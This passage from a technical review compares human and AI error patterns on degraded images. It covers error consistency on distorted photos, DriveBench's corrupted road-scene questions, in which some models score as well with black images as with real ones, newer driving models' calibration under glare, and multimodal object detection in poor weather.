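Δ = (average score on distorted images − average score on undistorted images) ÷ standard deviation on undistorted images

The score is the logit of a person's accuracy, ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)). Accuracy on undistorted images clusters near 100%, and the logit makes its distribution closer to normal. Scores on these images averaged 2.14, equivalent to about 89% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowered everyone's accuracy to 70%, the average score would be 0.85 and delta would be about −4.6. Dividing by the standard deviation on undistorted images alone keeps the unit the same for every distortion, even those that affect some people much more than others.

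A statistical clustering method then sorted the conditions into four ranges of difficulty. Xu and colleagues ranked the models without the extreme range, the conditions in which people did no better than guessing.

| Range | People's accuracy | People's errors | Models closest to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | About normal | Too few to compare well | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately lower | Often on the same images, with the same wrong answers | CLIP-type models and convolutional networks |
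| Far | Much lower, but above chance | Less alike, especially in the wrong answers given | CLIP-type models and vision transformers |
| Extreme | At chance | Little in common | Not ranked |

In the near range, different people tended to fail on the same pictures, and several of them often mistook a degraded picture for the same wrong object. As difficulty increased, errors depended more on the individual. Low contrast was an exception. Even when it was severe, people agreed strongly about which pictures they could recognise, but when two of them were wrong they seldom gave the same answer. Fog and darkness both lower contrast, so something similar could happen on the road, but the experiment included no road scenes.

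To rank the models, the researchers averaged each model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided by the same average between people. The 31 models fell into three families, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Vision transformers, unlike convolutional networks, cut a picture into patches and relate each patch to all the others. In the near range, convolutional networks were significantly closer to people than vision transformers were. Blur was the only near-range distortion for which vision transformers had higher error consistency with people. In the far range, vision transformers were closer to people, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for both ranges, but this seems to be a mistake, since the abstract, results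 and discussion all support the order given here.

The third family, which the paper calls "vision-language models", was the most consistently close to people. It consists of several versions of the caption-matching system CLIP, plus BLIP, an older model that can also write captions. None is a conversational model like GPT-4o, so the ranking gives no evidence about multimodal models in the usual sense.

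There are other reasons not to lean on the ranking too heavily:

- The families differ in training as well as design. The convolutional networks learned from a labelled collection of about a million photographs, whereas CLIP learned from a huge number of captioned pictures from the web. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two influences.
- One of the nine "vision transformers" is EfficientNet, which is actually a convolutional network.
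- Matching difficulty for people does not match it for models. Where a convolutional network fails on almost everything, its kappa has to be low, so some of the collapse in the far range simply reflects poor accuracy.

The gap between models and the human ceiling is a firmer result. For almost every model, error consistency with people was lower than error consistency between people, and Xu and colleagues conclude that no model approaches the ceiling. The gap was smaller when comparing which wrong answers people and models gave. On mildly degraded pictures, several models came close to the level of misclassification agreement between people, so some of the same cues mislead both.

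### More accurate than people, with different errors

Li and colleagues did test conversational models on LAION-C, the collection of deliberately unusual distortions. They compared 11,400 answers from their 19 students, 600 from each, with the answers of image classifiers, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The students and models all chose from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five levels of severity.

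| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 50.8 | 58.0 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 53.6 |
| Redrawn in vertical strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 58.2 |
| "Glitched" strips and colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.2 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 98.6 |
| Covered in geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 81.0 |
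| Covered in stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 53.4 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 67.5 |

The best classifiers were far more accurate than the best people when something covered the object or altered its brightness, and about as accurate when the distortion broke up the whole picture. GPT-4o was more accurate overall than the average person. A few years earlier, people had outperformed every model on similar tests.

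The models' errors had not become correspondingly humanlike. Li and colleagues report error consistencies between 0 and 0.4 (the caption to their plot says 0.15 to 0.45), about the same range as for older models on other pictures. They conclude that the best models succeed in different ways from people. One likely way is by using the background, since some models still named the object at the highest severity, when the stickers hid about 92% of it.

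This conclusion is plausible, but kappa is weak evidence for it. Only one person saw each picture, so the figures can't be compared with the agreement between two people. The models' higher accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. On the checkerboard pictures, the best classifier was right 98.6% of the time and the average person 53.1%, so kappa could not exceed about 0.03 even if people failed on every picture that the classifier got wrong. A low kappa would then mainly reflect how few errors the classifier made.

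The wrong answers are more revealing because they look like machine-specific failures. When asked for its reasons, Gemini described the head and front legs of a dog in a mosaic that showed a fish. When GPT-4o failed on a picture covered in stickers, it typically named something in the stickers instead of the larger image. However, these are selected examples, and nobody calculated misclassification agreement.

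Li and colleagues also showed that people sometimes failed on these pictures even though the necessary information was present. Training a vision transformer on the distortions raised its accuracy on the most severe vertical strokes from 19% to 90%.

### Models that reach the human ceiling

More recent conversational models have reached the human ceiling in at least one test. Athreya and Malladi gave 80 of the silhouettes to 45 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The models chose from the same 16 options as the ten people, who were right 72% of the time on average. Thirty-four models were more accurate than that. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also had error consistencies of 0.54 to 0.59 with the group, above the average of 0.49 between two people. The other 30 were below this ceiling, with a median error consistency 78% as high.

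This result qualifies the earlier finding, based on older and simpler models, that no model comes near the ceiling, but it doesn't overturn that finding for degraded images in general. A silhouette removes colour and texture but keeps a sharp outline, and with only 80 pictures the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence interval includes the human average, so it matched people's consistency with each other but did not clearly exceed it. Models with similar accuracy also differed widely in how closely their errors matched people's, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

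Some of the remaining gap may arise because people in these tests see each picture for only a fifth of a second, when the visual system picks up mostly coarse detail. Wolff and colleagues blurred pictures before passing them to a CLIP-type model, and its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. The blur that worked best roughly reproduced the effect of brief viewing. Shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised consistency to 0.35, so routine resizing can change which images a model fails on as well as how many.

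The blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. This probably accounts for some of the improvement in kappa, which can be highest when two viewers are equally accurate. The drop in accuracy also shows why human-like errors are not always desirable. A viewer that is right on every image has a kappa of zero with everyone, and few people would want it to make more mistakes to raise its kappa.

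### What "failing like a human" can mean

A model might fail like a human by finding the same images difficult, giving the same wrong answers, or losing accuracy at the same severity of degradation, and it can do any of these without the others. In the near range, for example, vision transformers were often at least as accurate as other models, but their errors were the least similar to human errors. Matching errors are necessary for concluding that two viewers use the same strategy, but they are not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can use different methods and always produce the same list.

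Whether a model and a person fail on the same image also depends on which person is chosen. If seven people in ten recognise a blurred object and a model doesn't, the model shares its failure with the other three. It is therefore better to test several drivers or radiologists on each image and report the proportion who got it right than to label the model's error "shared" or "machine-specific".

The results so far come from pictures with one main object, a short list of categories and roughly equal numbers of each. A driving scene may contain a dozen objects, and a viewer can miss one, invent one or misplace one, so researchers must decide what counts as the same error before they can calculate kappa. The people in these experiments also had at most two and a half seconds to look, far less than a radiologist spends on a scan. With more time, people make fewer errors, and a larger share of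 the remaining errors are lapses of attention, which Wolff and colleagues expect to be less consistent from one person to the next. The human ceiling could therefore be quite different for a radiologist than for a student glancing at silhouettes.

Medical labels are also less certain than labels for photographs of everyday objects, because the "correct" reading of a scan is sometimes another doctor's opinion. If that doctor and the radiologist in the study make the same mistake, a model that reads the scan correctly will appear to make an error specific to machines.

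Screening adds the problem that disease is rare. Suppose a radiologist and a network each read 1,000 mammograms, ten of which show cancer. Each misses three cancers and raises 50 false alarms, ten of them on the same images. If they miss the same three cancers, kappa is 0.20, and if they miss entirely different ones, it is 0.14. The difference matters greatly to patients, since in the second case at least one viewer finds each cancer, but kappa changes little because most of the errors are false alarms. Researchers studying missed cancers need to compare errors on the cancer cases separately, and to collect enough of those cases for the comparison to be reliable.

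## Drivers and multimodal models answering questions about corrupted road scenes

In DriveBench, people and multimodal models answered questions about the same kinds of road scene. People could tell how a nearby vehicle or pedestrian was moving in 93.3% of clean images but only about 61% of corrupted ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell much less, from 59.0% to about 57%, but this doesn't show that it can interpret corrupted images, because it also scored 59.5% when Xie and colleagues gave it completely black images.

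### The questions and the people who answered them

Xie and colleagues chose 200 moments from nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded by six cameras around a car, and took their questions from the DriveLM dataset. They used one clean and 15 corrupted versions of each camera view, for a total of 19,200 images. The corruptions are brightness, darkness, snow, fog and rain; water or an obstruction on the lens; a crashed camera, lost frames and altered colour saturation; motion blur and zoom blur; and bit errors, a reduced colour palette and heavy video compression.

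| Task | Questions | Format | What the viewer has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 400 | Half multiple choice (three options), half open | Whether an object is going ahead, turning left or turning right; which objects matter |
| Prediction | 61 | Open | What to notice first on the way to the next location |
| Planning | 600 | Open | Which actions are safe, and which could cause a collision |
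| Behaviour | 200 | Multiple choice (four options) | The car's own steering and speed |

All 12 models answered every type of question. People, whose number and driving experience are unknown, answered only the multiple-choice questions, on 15 frames per condition. In the detailed results from Xie and colleagues, every human accuracy is a multiple of 1/15, which suggests that each figure comes from only 15 answers. On that assumption, people gave 14 correct answers out of 15 on clean images (95% confidence interval roughly 70% to 99%) and five out of 15 in fog (15% to 58%).

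The drop in fog is therefore too large to be chance, and so is the drop across all corruptions, where people gave about 137 right answers out of 225. Smaller differences mean little, such as the two-answer gap between people's scores in rain (80%) and with an obstructed lens (67%). On behaviour questions, people did slightly better in rain than in clear weather.

Xie and colleagues also tried not to show people the same frame under two corruptions. The clean and foggy scores therefore come largely from different frames, and some of the gap between them could be due to harder scenes rather than fog.

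### Scores with and without the image

The table gives accuracy in percent on the multiple-choice perception questions. The middle column averages the published figures for the 15 corruptions.

| Viewer | Clean | Corrupted | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | 60.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 56.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (both sizes) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
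| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 55.7 | 23.5 |
| InternVL2 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 44.1 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 17.5 |
| Oryx | 51.0 | 47.4 | 19.0 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 38.8 | 23.0 |
| Dolphins | 7.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 |

GPT-4o was more accurate than people for seven of the 15 corruptions, including darkness (63.5% versus 53.3%) and fog (61.0% versus 33.3%). Without the last column, a reader could easily conclude from these figures that GPT-4o sees better than people in fog.

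GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-1.5 did no better on these questions with a clean image than with a black one, and the smaller Qwen2-VL did barely better. Because the clean image helped them little or not at all, obscuring it with fog could not lower their scores much. Their level scores therefore don't show how well they can see.

GPT-4o may have used the images badly rather than ignored them. Xie and colleagues show several of its mistakes on clean images, and in some of them it judged direction relative to the picture frame instead of from the road user's point of view. For example, it decided that a pedestrian walking towards the left of the frame was turning left, when the right answer was "going ahead". Such mistakes could cancel out the points a model gains from seeing the scene, leaving it with the score it would have got by guessing. To find out whether this happened, researchers would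 need to compare GPT-4o's answers to each question with and without the image.

### How a model can answer without seeing

One DriveBench question asks about the movement of an object in the rear camera at coordinates 0.5443, 0.5639. The options are turning left, going ahead and turning right. A model with no image can still work out a good answer:

1. The camera's name places the object behind the car.
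2. The coordinates run from 0 to 1, starting at the top left corner. These ones put the object just right of centre and slightly below the middle, where a rear camera usually shows the road.
3. An object there is probably a vehicle following the car, and such vehicles usually drive straight on.
4. "Going ahead" is also the most common answer in the dataset, so it is the best guess even without the first three steps.

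When its image was black, the larger Qwen2-VL answered that the object appeared to be moving forward, with no visible sign of turning or stopping. The automatic marker gave this answer 75 out of 100, the same score as the model's answer with the clean image.

"Going ahead" is the correct answer to half of the multiple-choice perception questions. Both versions of LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50% in every condition, apparently because they always chose it. A model can therefore score 50% without using the image, well above the 33% expected from random guessing. The best models scored only about 60% on clean images. People had no reason to know how common the answer was. If their foggy frames had the same mix of answers, they would have scored higher by always choosing "going ahead" than they did by trying to read the image.

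Xie and colleagues separated the clues by drawing a red box around the object instead of giving its coordinates. They did this only with the smaller Qwen2-VL:

| How the question identifies the object | Clean image | No image |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the text | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Red box in the image | 56.0% | 50.0% |

With a black image and no coordinates, the model always chose "going ahead" and scored 50%. Adding the coordinates raised its score to 56.5%, and then adding the image raised it to 59.0%. So about 50 of the 59 points could come from choosing the most common answer. The gains from the coordinates and the image are rough estimates, because they amount to only 13 and five questions out of 200.

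The red-box test also showed some harm from corruption that was not apparent when the question gave coordinates. Under seven corruptions, including darkness, snow, fog and zoom blur, the model's accuracy fell from 56.0% to between 48.5% and 52.0%, close to the score for always choosing "going ahead". Xie and colleagues describe the model's performance in this test as largely unchanged. When the question gave coordinates, accuracy never fell below 54.5%.

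Guessing works even better on the original DriveLM questions. About 79% of the answers to its behaviour questions are "going straight". DriveLM-Agent, a model trained on the dataset, scored over 90% on perception questions after the researchers set all its visual information to zero. Xie and colleagues chose their 200 frames partly to reduce this imbalance, but they let common answers stay frequent because real traffic mostly goes straight.

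When the smaller Qwen2-VL also received the two previous frames, its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 61.0% with clean images and fell from 56.5% to 51.5% with black ones. The gap between the two therefore widened from 2.5 to 9.5 points. Xie and colleagues stress that the model still scored above 50% with black images, but the wider gap suggests that some of the weakness comes from testing with single frames. They did not test the effect of adding earlier frames when the images were corrupted.

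### Models that lost accuracy without the image

Six models were much less accurate when the image was black. The larger Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, Phi-3 from 54.5% to 17.5%, InternVL2 from 56.5% to 23.5% and Oryx from 51.0% to 19.0%. LLaVA-NeXT fell by about 20 percentage points and DriveLM-Agent by about 17.

Most of these scores are far below the 33% expected from guessing, so the models were not just choosing the most common answer. They may have declined to choose an option, which is the right response to a black image but counts as an error here. They may also have chosen turns too often. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

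This makes it hard to tell whether the larger Qwen2-VL is robust. Its accuracy dropped to 39.0% with a crashed camera and 29.5% with lost frames, both of which turn views black, but stayed between 55.5% and 61.5% under the other 13 corruptions. Compared with its score on black images, it seems to have kept nearly all of its visual ability in fog and snow. But it would also have scored about 50% if it answered "going ahead" whenever it could see something but not enough to judge. The no-image score is too low a baseline for a model that declines to answer questions about black images and guesses on poor ones.

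LLaVA-NeXT and Phi-3 show clearer losses from corruption. LLaVA-NeXT fell from 55.0% to 41.5% in snow and 44.0% in fog, and Phi-3 fell from 54.5% to 33.0% in darkness. Both models look fragile next to GPT-4o, but the corruptions did at least affect their answers.

The behaviour questions are less informative because most of the models scored near chance even on clean images. GPT-4o chose the right steering and speed 25.5% of the time with clean images and 24.0% with no images, when guessing would give about 25%. People were right about two-thirds of the time. DriveLM-Agent was the best model, with 44.0% on clean images and 25.5% on black ones, but the 200 frames come from the training portion of the dataset its developers used, so it may have been trained on some of these scenes and their answers.

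Xie and colleagues repeated part of the test on BDD-OIA, another driving dataset, with four models and five corruptions. They report that scores again stayed close to those on clean images. This was true of LLaVA-1.5, whose F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed and false actions) was 27.0 on clean images, between 25.8 and 28.5 on corrupted ones, and 17.6 with no image. But Phi-3.5 fell from 29.1 on clean images to 15.7 in snow, almost the same as its no-image score of 15.4, so snow apparently removed everything the model had been getting from the picture.

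### Scores that reward a good explanation

Xie and colleagues base most of their conclusions on a score from 0 to 100 instead of accuracy. An older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared each written answer with a reference answer and awarded points for correctness and the quality of the explanation. It did not see the images. On the behaviour questions the results were:

| Viewer | Clean | Corrupted | No image |
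|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.5 | 54.1 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

GPT-4o scored higher without the image than with it, even though its accuracy fell slightly. The gain must have come from its explanations, which apparently earned more points when it had no picture to describe. Even if every right answer had earned the full 100 points, its wrong answers must have averaged at least 27 points with the image and 34 without it.

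The scores for open questions have the same problem. On planning questions, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clean images, 73.2 with black ones and 84.1 with a crashed camera. In one example, a motorcycle was behind and to the left of the car, and the right action was to keep going at the same speed. With the clean image, the larger Qwen2-VL mistook the motorcycle for a stop sign, advised stopping and got 43 points. With a black image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary and advised slowing down or stopping. This answer was also wrong but sounded more careful, and it got 77.

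Because people wrote no explanations, they scored only 47.7 on clean perception questions despite choosing the right option 93.3% of the time. In the main results, GPT-4o's comparison score is 35.4, but that includes the open perception questions, which people did not answer. On the multiple-choice questions alone, GPT-4o scored 41.9, six points behind people, while its accuracy was 34 percentage points lower. On behaviour questions, people's scores closely follow their accuracy, so the marker seems to have given full credit for a right choice without an explanation. But people earned little or nothing for wrong answers, whereas GPT-4o could still earn credit for them.

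The main figures are the same in the first version of the paper and the one published at a computer vision conference in 2025, but the published paper and its supplement disagree in places. On clean behaviour questions, the paper gives people 69.5 for both score and accuracy, while the supplement gives a score of 65.0 and an accuracy of 66.7%. On corrupted perception questions, the paper gives people an average score of 38.3, while the figures in the supplement average 32.4. These differences don't change the overall result, but they are another reason to treat the size of people's loss as approximate.

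The first version describes a preference for frames that GPT-4o could interpret. This preference would tend to raise GPT-4o's score on clean images and make any later drop look bigger, so it cannot explain why there was hardly any drop.

### What happens when the question names the corruption

Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the questions to test whether the models had missed it or had noticed it and answered anyway. Naming it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions under 14 of the 15 corruptions, by about eight points on average. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by almost 20 points on average and by 37 with water on the lens. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy hardly changed.

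Accuracy fell partly because models more often replied that they could not determine from the image how the object was moving when the prompt named the corruption. That reply counts as a wrong answer, although a driver would want it from a system that can't make out the object. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models can detect corruption to some extent but acknowledge it only when prompted.

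The evidence for this is suggestive, but the experiment has no control that pairs a question mentioning fog with a clear image. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the models were responding to the image or relying on the mention of fog in the question. A language model had also rewritten the questions, and about 9% of the perception questions are missing from the new set, so the two sets differ in more than the name of the corruption.

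In a second, more direct experiment, Xie and colleagues asked the models to identify the corruption. The two best, Oryx and the larger Qwen2-VL, were right about 52% of the time on average, and GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. GPT-4o did best on weather and lighting (57%) and worst on water or obstructions on the lens (29%). LLaVA-1.5 identified 62% to 70% of the weather and lighting corruptions, although it had earlier answered "going ahead" whatever the image. So a model may be able to recognise fog without taking it into account when it answers a question about traffic.

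Some of the correct answers counted in these averages may also be guesses. The larger LLaVA-1.5 was right about 80% of the time for the two kinds of blur and 16% of the time for transmission errors, which could mean that it tends to answer "blur" when unsure.

### Newer driving models

DriveBench's models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five newer ones with at most about ten billion parameters, which they considered small enough to be practical in a car. Three are general models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B). DriveFusionQA-4B has extra training on driving questions, and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5-10B is a driving model that can also plan a vehicle's path. The researchers simulated glare, fog, motion blur and an obstructed lens, at a random severity for each image.

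On 1,000 questions from DrivingVQA, a dataset based on French driving theory tests, the new models behaved much like the old ones. Their accuracy on clean images ranged from 45.5% to 55.8%, and no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Theory questions also test knowledge of the rules and have two to four options, so a model might answer many of them without the picture. The main results include no blank-image test, so these steady scores are as hard to interpret as GPT-4o's.

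Results differed on the 1,117 questions from NuScenes-QA, which ask what objects are present, how many there are and what they are doing. Models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4 judged whether they matched the reference. The table gives accuracy and calibration error as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, fog | Accuracy, glare | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, glare |
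|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 45.1 | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 42.3 | 37.2 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 40.6 | 29.5 | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 35.2 | 29.8 | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 |

Glare lowered the accuracy of four of the five models by 4.9 to 12.6 points, so these models were using the images. Fog lowered their accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.8 points. The fifth model, DriveFusionQA-4B, became slightly more accurate under every corruption, a pattern like that of Phi-3.5 in DriveBench.

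The calibration results are more worrying. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B was right 29.5% of the time, with a calibration error of 63.4 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%. The same calculation for clean images gives about 92%. Glare therefore reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third but apparently did not lower its confidence. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, rose from 47.5 to 60.0. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 50% would score 25.

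Mammen and colleagues also checked whether a model's uncertainty could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this with an AUC, where 50 is no better than chance. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, glare lowered the AUC from 64.7 to 52.1, so a warning to the driver based on this uncertainty would have been almost useless in those conditions. For DriveFusionQA-4B, it fell from 61.6 to 54.9, even though accuracy and calibration error both improved slightly. On the theory questions, the AUC was between 49 and 58 for every model, with or without corruption.

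The newer results therefore match DriveBench's pattern on one set of questions but not on another. This difference may be due to the questions as much as the models, because the number of cars in a picture is harder to guess than whether one of them is going straight. The main results also include no human viewers, so they cannot show whether the same glare would have hurt a driver's performance as much.

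Mammen and colleagues then tried to reduce the losses with a method that enhances the parts of the image the model attends to most. It raised Alpamayo's score on the theory questions by 6.7 to 7.8 points under the four corruptions and by 7.4 points on clean images, so it seems to have improved the model's use of images in general. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points it had lost to glare on the NuScenes-QA questions. LLaVA-OneVision-7B became less accurate on those questions in every condition.

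## Finding objects in fog, rain and darkness

The questions in DriveBench tell a model where to look, but a car's vision system has to find the objects itself, drawing a box around each one and naming it. Specialist networks called detectors have long done this job. Zhou and colleagues gave it to ten multimodal models, and the best of them beat a widely used detector on road scenes with naturally poor weather or light. The detector did better on a second group of scenes, where the degradation was artificial or came from human activity. No people took this test, so the evidence about them comes from a separate experiment with drivers at night.

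### Scoring a box

Researchers measure how well a predicted box fits the labelled one by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that either box covers

An IoU of 1 means the boxes match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. Most tests count a box as correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5. A 100-by-100-pixel box that is the right size but sits 20 pixels too far right and 20 pixels too low has an IoU of only 0.47, so it fails and counts as two errors, a false box and a missed object.

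Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and users ignore boxes below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Suppose a frame contains four pedestrians and a detector returns five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong.

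| Boxes accepted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 60% | 75% |

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. In this example, the first two pedestrians add 0.25 each, the third adds 0.25 × 0.75 and the missed one adds nothing, for a total of 0.69. Average precision can't exceed the highest recall, which is 0.75 here.

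Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over all object classes, so a rare class such as buses counts as much as cars. mAP50 accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5. The stricter mAP50:95 averages the results at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so tightly fitting boxes score higher.

### Why a model can name an object but misplace it

A typical detector outputs coordinates as numbers, and its training rewards it for getting closer to the right position. Most multimodal models write coordinates the way they write words, one piece of text at a time. According to *LocateAnything* (2026), models commonly either spell out the digits, so 1024 becomes "1", "0", "2", "4", or use special symbols that each stand for a position. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025) points out that this kind of training can penalize a miss of a pixel or two disproportionately, which makes precise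 placement hard to learn.

A model may also locate an object correctly but report it in the wrong format. *FindIt* (2026), a test of nine multimodal models, varied the box format requested in the prompt, for example two opposite corners or a centre with a width and height. Models often returned four numbers as requested, but in the format they had learned in training. Suppose a car's box runs from 0.40 to 0.60 across the picture and from 0.50 to 0.70 down it. A model trained on corners writes 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70. A program expecting a centre and size reads those numbers as a box with about ten times the area, so the IoU is only about 0.10.

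Models often placed boxes poorly, even in the format that suited each one best. On three sets of ordinary images, every reply from GPT-5.4 followed the requested format, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false boxes, averaged 42.5%. Qwen3-VL, an open model with about eight billion parameters, averaged 66.9%. General ability is therefore a poor guide to how well a model places boxes.

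The problem isn't inherent to multimodal models. *Jag* (2026) adapts a very small one, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to output the four coordinates in a single step, much as a detector does.

### Ten multimodal models on difficult road scenes

Zhou and colleagues used PeSOTIF, a collection of 1,126 frames, each chosen because something in it was likely to make a vision system fail. The frames come from experiments with rain and lighting, videos of accidents, and existing image collections. Three experienced drivers labelled the objects in 11 categories and judged that the conditions could make about half the objects harder to recognise.

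One group of frames shows ordinary or unusual objects that are hard to interpret, such as overturned cars and animals on the road. The other shows poor conditions (rain, snow, airborne particles or difficult light), which the makers divided into "natural" and "handcraft". The handcraft category includes some synthetic scenes, but it also covers real effects of human activity, such as full-beam headlamps, vehicle exhaust and construction dust. Zhou and colleagues describe the handcraft scenes simply as synthetic.

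The ten models were Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google; Grok 2 and Grok 4 from xAI; GPT-5 from OpenAI; Claude 4.5 from Anthropic; Qwen 3-Max from Alibaba; Doubao from ByteDance; and Hunyuan 2.0 from Tencent. Every model received the same prompt, which contained an explanation of the ruler marks on the picture and instructions to act as an image recognition expert and list every object, giving its category, centre, width and height, and whether it was critical to safety. A program extracted the boxes from each reply and compared them with the labels.

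Gemini 3 had the highest mAP50 overall, followed by Doubao and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three beat the detector, a version of YOLOv5. In natural conditions, Gemini 3 scored 0.717 and the detector 0.422. On the handcraft scenes, the detector had a higher mAP50 than any of the ten models, although Doubao found more of the objects. On the difficult objects, the detector's mAP50 was competitive, but its recall was much lower than Gemini 3's. Zhou and colleagues don't give separate scores for rain, snow, fog and darkness, so the scores in natural conditions can't be attributed to any one of them.

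The detector's lead on the handcraft scenes has been interpreted as greater geometric precision, but mAP50 can't show this by itself because it also depends on labels, missed objects and false boxes. The earlier PeSOTIF paper reported that its own YOLOv5 detector scored 0.630 mAP50 but only 0.275 mAP50:95 on the handcraft scenes, a steeper fall than on the natural scenes, where the scores were 0.422 and 0.241. The boxes therefore seem to have fitted less tightly on the handcraft scenes, where the detector was supposedly more precise.

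The prompt also limited how precisely the multimodal models could place a box, because it specified coordinates to two decimal places. In a frame 800 pixels wide and 600 high, rounding can move a box's centre by up to four pixels sideways and three vertically. For a nearby car 80 pixels wide and 60 high, this shift leaves the IoU at 0.82 or higher. For a distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 24 high, it can lower the IoU to 0.28, so a model could detect the pedestrian and still get no credit. The prompt's box format, a centre and size, may also have lowered scores, because none of the nine models in *FindIt* gave its best results on ordinary images in that format.

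False boxes are harder to assess because Zhou and colleagues don't report how many there were. A model can have high recall by listing every object likely to be on a street, but a car that brakes for pedestrians who aren't there is dangerous. The prompt also didn't ask for confidence scores, which average precision uses to rank the boxes. If all five boxes in the pedestrian example had the same confidence, average precision would be about 0.45 instead of 0.69, so this omission may have lowered the multimodal models' scores.

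### How much better the multimodal models were

Zhou and colleagues report that the best models exceeded the detector's recall by over 25% in natural conditions. They don't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, but percentage points are more likely. Their mAP50 figures for the detector match those published by PeSOTIF's makers to three decimal places, so they probably took its recall, 31.8%, from the same source. The best models' recall would then be about 40% if the 25% is a relative increase, or about 57% if it is in percentage points. Average precision can't exceed recall, so a recall of 40% is very hard to reconcile with Gemini 3's mAP50 of 0.717.

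The detector's recall of 31.8% is lower than its mAP50 of 42.2%, which the same rule makes impossible under Zhou and colleagues' definition of recall. PeSOTIF must have calculated recall more strictly, perhaps by including higher IoU thresholds. If Zhou and colleagues calculated the multimodal models' recall more leniently, part of the 25% lead comes from the difference in formulas.

The difference in mAP50 is better evidence, but it also depends on how the makers trained and ran the detector. They trained it on 70,000 images from BDD100K, a large set of American road scenes that includes night driving, and 270 pictures of traffic cones. The subset scores appear to come from five trained copies of YOLOv5 combined, though one copy did about as well overall (0.459 compared with 0.447). In their main detector tests on PeSOTIF, they discarded boxes with a confidence below 25%, whereas on ordinary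 scenes they had kept almost all boxes. Doing so can only lower recall, and it usually lowers mAP.

Longer training also raised YOLOv5's mAP50 on PeSOTIF by 12 points, from 0.340 after five passes through the BDD100K images to 0.459 after 60. The 30-point gap between Gemini 3 and the detector in natural conditions therefore can't be attributed to architecture alone. A revised version of the comparison adds a newer detector, RT-DETRv4, but doesn't state its training data, so it can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

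Some PeSOTIF frames come from online videos and public datasets, so the multimodal models may also have had an advantage if their web training data included those frames. PeSOTIF has no clean version of each frame, so the comparison can't show which system's performance drops more in bad weather.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the detector and the models have complementary strengths. This is plausible, since their ranking changes from one group of scenes to another, but average scores don't show whether they miss the same pedestrians. Researchers could check by comparing the results object by object, and could use the drivers' labels to count separately for the objects that people thought were hard.

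Speed is a more immediate obstacle. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 took over 50 seconds per image, enough time for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 1.4 kilometres. Doubao and Claude took about five seconds. The detectors in the PeSOTIF paper ran at about 30 frames per second on a self-driving test platform. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest using multimodal models to check a faster system rather than to replace it.

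### Detectors trained only in clear daylight

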